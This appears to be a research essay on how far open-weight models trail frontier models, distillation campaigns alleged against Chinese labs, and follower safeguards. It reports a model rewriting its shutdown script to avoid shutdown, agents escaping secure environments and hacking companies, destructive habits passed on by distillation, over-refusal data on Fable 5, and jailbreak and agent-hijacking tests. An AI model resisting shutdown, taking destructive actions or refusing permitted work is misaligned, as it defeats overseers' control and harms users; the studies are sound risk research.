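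GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI measured 75% for GLM-5.2 and 79% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a test CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Epoch AI acknowledges that this kind of difference between public and private tests probably makes its estimates of the lag too short.

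The measured lag also depends on the length of the tasks. CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and found it slightly ahead of GPT-5, then three months old, on one set of competition mathematics problems. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges that a model works through as an agent, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40%, against 73.5% for GPT-5 and 47% for Opus 4. Opus 4 was five and a half months old, so the lag on that test was longer than that. An index that mixes short questions with long tasks gives a lag somewhere in between. Short questions also no longer separate models when scores are near the maximum. On the mathematics tests in CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, every score for that model and GPT-5.5 was between 96% and 100%.

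Evaluators also vary in how hard they try to get a model's best performance. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI did no special tuning for the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. A patient attacker could do that tuning and also fine-tune the model. The US and British institutes tested the frontier models with the public versions' safeguards switched off, so their results show what the models can do without safeguards, rather than what the public can get from them. For someone those safeguards would stop, open-weight models are therefore less far behind in practice than the lag suggests.

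These figures measure how long followers took to match the frontier's past achievements, so they don't predict how long followers will take to match today's frontier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were two of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI has seen, and AISI says its estimate cannot predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. The usual calculation can be misleading just after such a jump. If the frontier leaps ahead in April and a follower releases a model in May that equals the frontier of March, the calculated lag is two months, even if followers then need a year to match the April leap.

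Release dates can understate the frontier's lead, because companies have models before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues report that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They also calculate that Anthropic released Fable 114 days after Mythos finished training, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026. Adding 114 days would nearly double a four-month lag. The right correction is smaller, since followers also spend time between training a model and releasing it, and some frontier models are never released.

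### Which lag matters for risk

For misuse, the relevant lag starts when a frontier model first has a specific dangerous ability and ends when people can download the weights of a model that is good enough at the same thing. The weights for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 came out up to two weeks after launch, so measuring to the launch date slightly understates the lag.

A follower may become able to do the same type of work as a frontier model before it matches that model's scores. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and described it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own from start to finish. By late September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Its weights had been public since 28 August, which makes the lag four to five months. Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months, counted from GLM-5.3's release, would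 put it level with closed models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The two estimates can both be true if GLM-5.3 does the same type of work less reliably than Mythos Preview. Anthropic sells competing models and has an interest in how people see GLM-5.3, but Epoch AI's tests of the model on the Firefox browser also produced working exploits. This was a quick change from July, when Kimi K3 failed to achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 Chrome flaws.

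Results on long tasks are a better guide to a whole attack on an organisation than results on short ones, which favours the upper part of AISI's range of estimates. Even the long-task results may make the followers look closer to the frontier than they are, because AISI's test environments have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that only just succeeds there might fail against a well-run company, where the frontier models' greater reliability would matter more.

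If the danger lies in what a company's unreleased model might do, the lag between public releases understates the real lag by however long the company kept the model to itself. General indices such as Epoch AI's are most useful for economic questions, like whether customers will switch to a cheaper model, but are a poor guide to any one dangerous skill.

How precisely the lag needs to be known depends on what the estimate is used for. In the earlier worked example, with a follower hazard of 2% a year over three years, the probability of catastrophe is 5.5% with a four-month lag and 4.8% with an eight-month lag, so the choice of estimate barely changes the total. But an eight-month lag gives defenders twice as long to repair vulnerable software before attackers have the same tools.

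### What the models cost to run

The lag determines when people can download a capability, but how many can then use it depends partly on price. AISI calculated that one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both always solved, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its real costs may have differed.

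Part of this advantage comes from comparing new open-weight models with older flagships. CAISI instead compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. According to Willison, Kimi K3.1 Pro launched at half the price per token (a word fragment that models read or write) of Opus 5.5, and the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

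Prices are too low to stop many serious attackers. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and that code reveals where the flaw is. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes for Firefox into exploits that needed only one click from the victim. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Running the largest models privately is harder. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, about 175 times the 16 gigabytes that the smaller gpt-oss model needs. Most people who want to use Kimi K3.1 Pro will therefore have to rent computers or use a hosting service. Models that fit on a home computer's graphics card take longer to catch up with the frontier. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that such models matched the frontier's performance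 within a year.

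## How do frontier capabilities reach followers, and how much is due to distillation?

Followers have stayed within months of the frontier on much smaller budgets. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). More computing power generally produces a better model, so a gap that large ought to leave followers far behind. US officials and companies attribute much of the catching up to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. But capabilities also reach followers by several more ordinary routes, and people disagree about how much distillation adds to them.

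### Cheaper training, published methods, staff and chips

The cost of training a model to any given standard falls as chips and algorithms improve. If it falls threefold a year, to take an illustrative rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget can match the leader's current model after

T = ln 10 / ln 3 ≈ 2.1 years

The measured lags are far shorter than cheaper training alone would predict. To produce an eight-month lag that way, the cost of training would have to fall about thirtyfold a year. Part of the explanation is that company budgets differ more than the computing power used to train individual models. Epoch AI finds that the best open models are not very far behind frontier models in training compute, although the gap has grown.

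Leaders get the same savings as followers. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, who study the spread of AI capabilities, distinguish an access effect, which lets more developers afford any given level of capability, from a performance effect, which gives every developer, including the leader, a better model for its money. The biggest spenders are therefore still likely to reach new capabilities first, even as older ones spread.

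Epoch AI judges each of the other routes by whether it gives more help to developers with less computing power. For example, a new technique that makes everyone's training three times as efficient leaves a tenfold gap in computing power unchanged.

Published research clearly speeds followers up. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Several companies followed OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months, some with several times less computing power. Merely knowing that something is possible can persuade a company to work on it. But a follower that learned a new method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much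 more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying evidently doesn't spare them most of the research. Leaders read followers' papers too, especially those of companies like DeepSeek that publish their methods along with their weights.

Researchers carry knowledge when they change jobs, and they move both to and from the leading labs. Some have left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, while others leave universities for the richest labs. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. On balance, these moves may well help the frontier labs more than the followers.

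Access to chips limits all the other ways followers gain capabilities, since every method needs machines to run on. US export controls restrict which chips Chinese companies can buy, though the companies can get around this by smuggling chips or renting computers abroad. In July 2026 the US government accused Moonshot AI of using banned Nvidia chips, according to the OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026).

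The fastest route would be theft of the weights. A thief who copied them would have the finished model that day, with no training and none of the host's safeguards. Most of what US officials called stealing in 2026 was the use of customer accounts to collect a model's answers. This never yields the weights, but it is the only route that Epoch AI thinks helps followers substantially more than leaders.

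### How distillation works

The original method was a way to make small models out of large ones. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained a small model, the student, to match the probabilities that a large model, the teacher, gave to every possible answer. For a language model, the training software adjusts the student to reduce

L = Σ p_T(w) · log[p_T(w) / p_S(w)]

where p_T(w) and p_S(w) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to w as the next word, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. L is zero when the two agree completely. Suppose the teacher reads "the patient has a high" and gives 60% to "fever", 25% to "temperature" and 5% to "pulse". Ordinary text would show the student only that "fever" came next. The teacher's probabilities also show that "temperature" would have been a good choice and "pulse" a possible one.

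A competitor can't do this with a closed model, because the service returns text rather than the full set of probabilities. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that what people now call distillation is training on synthetic data. The developer collects prompts, sends them to the stronger model, keeps the best answers, and trains its own model to predict them word by word. Training now reduces −log p_S(w) for each word w the teacher wrote. Averaged over enough answers, this pushes the student towards the same target as the original method, but each answer carries far less information.

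This training comes after pre-training and before reinforcement learning. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert places it in supervised fine-tuning and in midtraining, a stage of extra training on selected material that follows the bulk of pre-training. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. Another model's attempts can't replace these, so the follower has to generate millions of its own, which accounts for most of the cost of reinforcement learning.

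A little distillation can make reinforcement learning much more productive. A model that solves a type of problem once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, and without a success there is nothing to reinforce. If imitating a teacher model raises its success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to 81%. Reinforcement learning can also work without a teacher. DeepSeek trained one early version of its R1 model from a pre-trained base with reinforcement learning alone, although the results were less polished.

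The most valuable text to copy is the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. Frontier developers now hide that reasoning or show only a summary, partly to prevent distillation. Lambert thinks followers get the reasoning anyway, because answers alone would be hard to train on. He thinks this also explains why some Chinese models introduce themselves as Anthropic's Claude, since they have learned to predict text in which Claude names itself.

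### What US companies and officials allege

Anthropic made the first detailed accusations in February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that spread the traffic over thousands of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day.

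*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US think tank SCSP, records that in June Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of distillation. Anthropic's next accusations, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), came in September and were much larger.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | In June | In September |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
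| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | | |
| Alibaba | | over 28.8 million | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Z.ai | | | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | | | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The columns can't be added together, because the June figure for Alibaba covers 22 April to 5 June and overlaps with the September one. Not every exchange is training data, either. Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to help build its own training systems, and that Moonshot secretly passed customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. If that is true, anyone who tested Kimi through Moonshot's own service, rather than by running the downloaded weights elsewhere, may have been testing Claude some of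 the time.

Only Anthropic can see its logs, and SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified the counts. There is better evidence that some large-scale distillation took place. Anthropic said other companies had seen the same actors on their services, and OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access US models, according to Just Security. In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun had made millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026)).

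The companies have said little in reply. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. Alibaba denied a separate allegation about supplying chips. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the September advisory the day after it came out, saying that it lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique. The US agencies and Anthropic also call distillation legitimate in itself, but they object to the false accounts and to copying a competitor's model without permission.

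The sharpest exchange was about Moonshot's Kimi K3. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused the company of stealing US technology. US officials said it had covertly distilled several models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. China rejected the accusation and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026)). Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and Kimi K3 had launched on 15 July (Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

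Xian's dates may be wrong. Cloutier and colleagues' calculation implies that Anthropic first released Fable in early June, which would have given Moonshot about five weeks to use it. Lambert agrees, though, that Fable 5 probably came too late to contribute to Kimi K3, and Anthropic said in September that the campaigns targeted its older Opus models. The timing is therefore a good argument against the claim about Fable 5, but not against the broader charge, because Anthropic had already accused Moonshot, five months before Kimi K3 appeared, of collecting 3.4 million exchanges with Claude.

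OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

### Experiments with small students

Researchers can measure the effect of distillation directly when they control both teacher and student. DeepSeek did this in 2025 by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on the outputs of its own R1 model. Epoch AI gives the scores on AIME (a difficult mathematics competition), MATH (easier competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions).

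| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student keeps most of the teacher's ability on MATH, but it keeps barely a third on the harder AIME problems. The MATH results alone suggest that distillation cuts the pre-training a model needs by a factor of a hundred or more, while the GPQA results suggest a several-fold reduction.

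Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, used the 7-billion-parameter student from that experiment as a teacher and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on its reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the teacher scored 87% and the student 57%. On MATH, the teacher scored 62% and the student 15%. DeepSeek reported a MATH score of 92.8% for the same 7-billion-parameter model, so the two experiments evidently tested it under different conditions.

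Allouah and colleagues mainly studied defences against distillation. One existing defence alters the teacher's wording to make its answers less useful for training. It cut the student's arithmetic score from 57% to 34%, but it also lowered the teacher's own accuracy by five points and nearly tripled the running time. That result assumed that the student learns equally from every answer. They then let the student weight each answer in proportion to exp(η·v), where v estimates how much training on the answer would help with the target task and η sets how selective the student is. The student's score recovered to 52%. A real distiller could also ask new questions or rewrite the answers, so the defence probably protects even less. Students trained on summaries from commercial frontier models still gained a meaningful amount, so replacing the full reasoning with summaries doesn't solve the problem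 either.

These experiments show that distillation works, is cheap, and is difficult to prevent. They don't show how many months closer to the frontier it brings a company like Moonshot. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, has nearly a thousand times as many parameters as the Llama student. A model that large has already learned most of what a 3-billion-parameter model could learn from a teacher, and it then goes through reinforcement learning that the small student never had. The large gain on arithmetic was also in a skill that every serious developer's models already have. To measure the effect on the lag, a developer would have to train the same large model twice, once with a rival's outputs and once with the next best data it could find. No developer has published such a comparison.

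Broader evidence is patchy. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but other improvements also contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and people choosing between GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. The small models do worse on questions that require knowing many facts. From this evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power "several times" without closing it.

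### How much of the catching up distillation explains

The US agencies give distillation a much larger role than Epoch AI does. In their advisory, they call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy (CyberScoop). Anthropic similarly wrote that the companies' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and so doesn't prove that export controls have failed. Anthropic supports export controls and competes with the companies it accuses, but it also has evidence that outsiders lack, including its own experiments. In those, distillation produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

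Lambert drew a different conclusion from the February figures. He estimated 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. By comparison, the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, a model he worked on, came to about 20 billion. He accepted that so much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but doubted that it was a crucial factor or that anyone could easily measure its effect on the lag. More text from a strong teacher doesn't reliably produce a better student, and sometimes produces a worse one. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model.

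DeepSeek's share may have mattered slightly more than that. At 25,000 tokens each, 150,000 exchanges come to nearly 4 billion tokens, about the amount Epoch AI says is enough to distil R1. But the models distilled from R1 were small and learned mostly to reason through problems, and DeepSeek already knew how to train models to do that. The September allegations are a bigger problem for Lambert's argument. If Anthropic's count is right, DeepSeek made 80 times as many requests in two weeks of July as in the whole campaign he dismissed.

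His argument about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the counts. When fine-tuning supplied most of the improvement over the base model, good examples from a rival helped a great deal. Developers have since scaled up reinforcement learning, which now supplies a larger share of final performance. Lambert writes in a later post that distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it has no data of its own, such as research-level physics problems. The first batch of answers gets the developer started, but much work remains before its model performs like GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, so a follower might do as well with an open-weight model that anyone may legally download.

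Some of the September allegations weaken this argument but do not refute it. Anthropic says that Chinese companies also used Claude during reinforcement learning, to write tasks, build practice environments and grade answers. Lambert had seen similar reports earlier, and thought the numbers too small and model graders too unreliable to matter much. The later campaigns are larger, and look more like using Claude as a research assistant than copying it. Any paying customer in a supported country can use Claude as a research assistant, within the limits of Anthropic's terms.

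Another sceptical explanation is that Chinese labs distil because good training data is scarce in China. US labs buy examples and corrections from specialist companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay engineers and consultants to write them. China has no comparable industry, according to the technology blog Interconnected, whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026. On this account, independent companies distil because they need data quickly, while labs inside Alibaba, Xiaomi or ByteDance can use their parent companies' data. Anthropic has since accused both Alibaba and Xiaomi of distillation, and says Alibaba's campaign is the largest it has measured. So distillation seems to attract even companies with other sources of data, perhaps because it is cheaper than paying experts. This fits the idea that followers could replace distillation by spending more.

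The history of the gap between US and Chinese models doesn't show how much distillation contributed. On Epoch AI's general index, as SCSP reads it, the best Chinese models trailed the best US ones by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. DeepSeek's distillation campaign, the earliest that the US agencies identified, had begun by late 2024. The gap widened over 2025 as the campaigns grew, which is not what one would expect if distillation were the main thing keeping Chinese models close. But the gap also depends on chip supplies and on how fast US companies move, and SCSP cautions that convergence doesn't establish its cause.

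Distillation probably gives followers a larger advantage relative to leaders than any other route does, especially in skills they are only starting to work on. But public evidence doesn't show that it is the core of their progress. Followers also have their own large training runs, competent researchers and reinforcement learning systems, and they can learn from other developers' open-weight models. The argument that followers set the risk assumes that capabilities spread rapidly, and that assumption doesn't depend on distillation alone, even if distillation shortens the lag.

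Distillation may matter more for particular dangerous skills than for general ability. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to distil cyberattack skills from Fable before releasing GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then allegedly switched to another US company's top model and used Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker. GLM-5.3 became the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but nobody outside Z.ai knows how much of its cyber capability came from the copied answers. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the risk also depends on the least careful frontier developers, because a distiller can learn a skill from whichever leading model has the weakest safeguards on it.

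### Does the student inherit the teacher's caution?

Anthropic warned in February that models built by illicit distillation were unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals. Kratsios, of the White House, wrote in an April memo that distillation campaigns could also strip away the guardrails meant to keep a model's outputs neutral and truthful (Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026)).

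Distillation doesn't copy the safeguards that a host runs around a model, because the student model learns from answers and the monitoring software isn't in them. Refusals are text like any other answer, so a student that saw enough of them would learn to refuse. But a company collecting examples of good programming has no reason to ask for instructions for a weapon, and it will probably discard any refusals it gets as failed answers. The student then learns to program without learning to refuse. Anthropic adds that the student may also gain abilities that the data barely covers. In its own experiments, better general reasoning from a frontier teacher helped the student towards dangerous biological and cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about either subject.

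Student models can also pick up habits that aren't visible in their training data. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a model trained on number sequences from a teacher with a particular preference could acquire that preference, mainly when both started from the same base model. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) tested whether unsafe actions spread in the same way.

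Dang and colleagues first trained a teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something, such as a spammer's account. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for harmless tasks like listing files. The researchers threw out every plan that contained a word such as "delete", "remove" or "purge", or that named a destructive tool, and trained a student, a fresh copy of the original Llama model, on the rest. Finally, they gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete the item or do something reversible like archiving it.

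The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The teacher's habit didn't cause all of this increase. A student of a teacher that had learned reversible actions in the same terse format still chose destruction 6.9% of the time, apparently because the format taught it to act at once instead of investigating. In a second test, the models could look around first and their actions took effect in a simulated system. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the student of the cautious teacher. A separate AI auditor found only one bad plan in 1,200 filtered plans, and removing it didn't reduce the effect.

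The size of the effect is uncertain, because three repetitions of the main experiment gave rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. The students also mostly obeyed when a task explicitly forbade destruction, so they had inherited a tendency to be destructive in unclear situations rather than a disregard for instructions. Dang and colleagues could not find what in the plans passed on the habit. The filter itself may have left a pattern, since it removed between 39% and 84% of the teacher's plans and kept only those for certain kinds of task.

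The danger is more limited for followers that distil from Claude or GPT than in the experiment, for two reasons. The experiment used a deliberately unsafe teacher, whereas frontier developers put considerable effort into making their models careful. The effect was also weaker across model families, with a Qwen student's rate rising only from 16.2% to 25.5%. Moonshot and Z.ai start from their own base models, so hidden habits should pass to them from Claude less easily than between two copies of Llama.

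Distillation may also transfer caution. When Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to prefer reversible actions, its student took the reversible option on 82.7% of tasks that called for deletion, compared with 1% for the original model. They had not filtered reversible actions out of the data, so the student may simply have imitated them. The result still suggests that a follower could copy a frontier model's caution along with its skills if it chose to collect examples of cautious behavior.

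The experiment is more worrying for models further down the chain. Small developers often distil from whatever open-weight model is cheapest, and some of those models have had their refusals removed. If the student shares a base model with such a teacher, as is common among the many variants of Llama and Qwen, it could acquire unsafe habits from data that passes both a keyword filter and an AI audit. Its developer would have to test the finished model's behaviour to detect them.

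## Do followers test and safeguard their models less than frontier labs?

A follower can copy a frontier model's skills without its caution, and on the public evidence most followers are less careful than frontier labs in practice. The size of the gap depends on what "careful" means. It can mean that the finished model refuses harmful requests, or that the developer tested for dangerous abilities before release and was prepared to act on the results. It can also mean good internal practice, such as guarding the weights against theft, supervising models that only staff can use, and publishing a policy that commits the company to particular steps.

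A company can do well on one safety practice and badly on another. Anthropic's models refuse many requests, yet *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that in 2026 agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. Refusals mostly stop opportunists. Testing matters most for an open-weight developer, because it can't recall its weights after release, while security and supervision matter most at a company whose unreleased models are ahead of everyone else's.

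### How often the models refuse

SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI risk, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and on dual-use biology tasks, which could serve either medicine or weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it.

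CAISI got more mixed results from the same Chinese model, GLM-5.2. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, all of which had a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building exploits for Chrome flaws. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent the model from helping with offensive work when the request is not overtly malicious. That would also explain SaferAI's result, if SaferAI's tasks looked like technical exercises.

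GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often and in more detail than the US models.

GLM-5.2 did better against agent hijacking, in which hostile instructions hidden in an email or document take over a model that is working for someone else. Publicly known attacks never succeeded against it. When CAISI used software to develop attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models did, though not as long as the closed US ones. Paying customers want this resistance because it protects them from outsiders. A developer therefore has a commercial reason to provide it, even if it gives little thought to the refusals that protect outsiders from misuse by users.

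CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from the downloaded weights on its own servers, without a host's safeguards, but tested the US models through cloud services with the public versions' safeguards switched on. This is a fair comparison for judging risk, because an attacker would face the same conditions as CAISI did with each model. It is unfair to Z.ai as a measure of the developers' effort, because Z.ai may run filters on its own service that CAISI never encountered.

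Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attacking a simulated company network when UK AISI and CAISI told it to. The US models in that assessment ran without their hosts' safeguards, so the results don't show how much weaker Kimi K3's safeguards were. AISI described its own tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, mainly on reverse engineering tasks.

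Open-weight models also differ greatly from one another. In December 2026 Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' blind votes, published its first safety ranking of models that work as agents (凤凰网, *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉*, 2026). Arena took 735 dangerous requests, covering cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, from 180,000 real conversations. It tested 15 open-weight models five times on each request in an environment cut off from the internet, and other AI models judged whether the tested models had helped.

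| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it complied |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines (US) | 3.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 8.4% |
| Average of 15 models | | about 15% |
| M3.1 Flash | MiniMax (China) | 44.2% |

M3.1 Flash complied at least once with 68.3% of the requests. If each run had independently had a 44.2% chance of compliance, that figure would have been about 95%, so the model seems to reliably refuse some requests and reliably accept others. Across all the models, compliance was higher for fraud (18.9%) than for cyberattacks (11.6%). In 29.5% of cases, a model took some action before eventually refusing, so a refusal at the end of a transcript is weak evidence that an agent did nothing harmful.

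Kimi K3.1 Pro's low rate is surprising given Kimi K3's performance in the British and American tests. Moonshot may have improved its safeguards between the two models. But the newer model might also do badly on the institutes' tests, because Arena chose requests that a model plainly ought to refuse, while building an exploit for a known flaw can look like ordinary security work.

Arena has not yet tested any closed models. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst in another new comparison of models working as agents. F5, which sells security products, found a similar pattern when it ranked 31 models in *Capability Is Closing the Open Closed Gap Security Is Not*. GLM-5.2 came fourth for capability but 24th for security. The ranking also has exceptions. MiniMax-M3 came tenth for security, well above most open-weight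 models of similar ability, although the related M3.1 Flash did worst in Arena's test. Grok 4.5, a closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, did badly in F5's ranking.

Safeguards also vary widely among closed models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack tried, while Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. Google is a frontier developer, so being at the frontier does not guarantee strong safeguards. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical weapons. In November that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

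### When refusing is not the careful choice

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on most of these tests. Fable 5 shows how much a cautious developer's model can refuse. The testing firm Vals AI ran it with an optional fallback that passes refused questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the pair scored 93% on the GPQA Diamond science questions. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the score fell to 56% when Vals AI counted refusals as failures. Fable 5 must therefore have refused more than a third of the questions on a test of ordinary scientific knowledge. Its overall score across Vals AI's tests barely changed, so the refusals were concentrated in the subjects that its safeguards cover.

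Refusals can also hurt defenders. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with commercial American models, which refused to analyse some of the malicious code. The staff then turned to a Chinese open-weight model, as Hall reported in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*. The Next Web identifies that model as GLM-5.2. In this case, the victim of an attack needed the readiness to help that SaferAI criticised.

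Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index intended to account for over-refusal by measuring how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. This is a better measure of care than a refusal rate alone. Over-refusal probably explains some of the difference between Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.2 in SaferAI's test, since many people have legitimate reasons to do security research or biology. But it can't explain why M3.1 Flash complied in 44% of attempts at requests that Arena chose because models should refuse them.

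### One model with and without its host's safeguards

The comparisons between companies mix up what a developer trained into its model with what a host added around it. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, separates the two in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) by testing one DeepSeek model with and without additional safeguards. It tested for cyberattack skills, biological and chemical risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and compared the model with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and the model's own April predecessor.

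In one set of tests, the model could avoid being shut down by rewriting the shutdown script. It did so in 40% of relevant cases without the host's safeguards and in 12% with them. Concordia AI also attacked the model with jailbreaks, adapting them as it went. Safety scores, which run from 0 to 100, fell by roughly 40 to 65 points depending on the type of risk. Adding the host's safeguards improved the model's resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, most in biology.

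With those safeguards on, the model was as safe as comparable open-weight models or safer, but only the results without them apply to downloaded copies. A company that hosts a model can also repair its safeguards. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide on 1 July after addressing the problem, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

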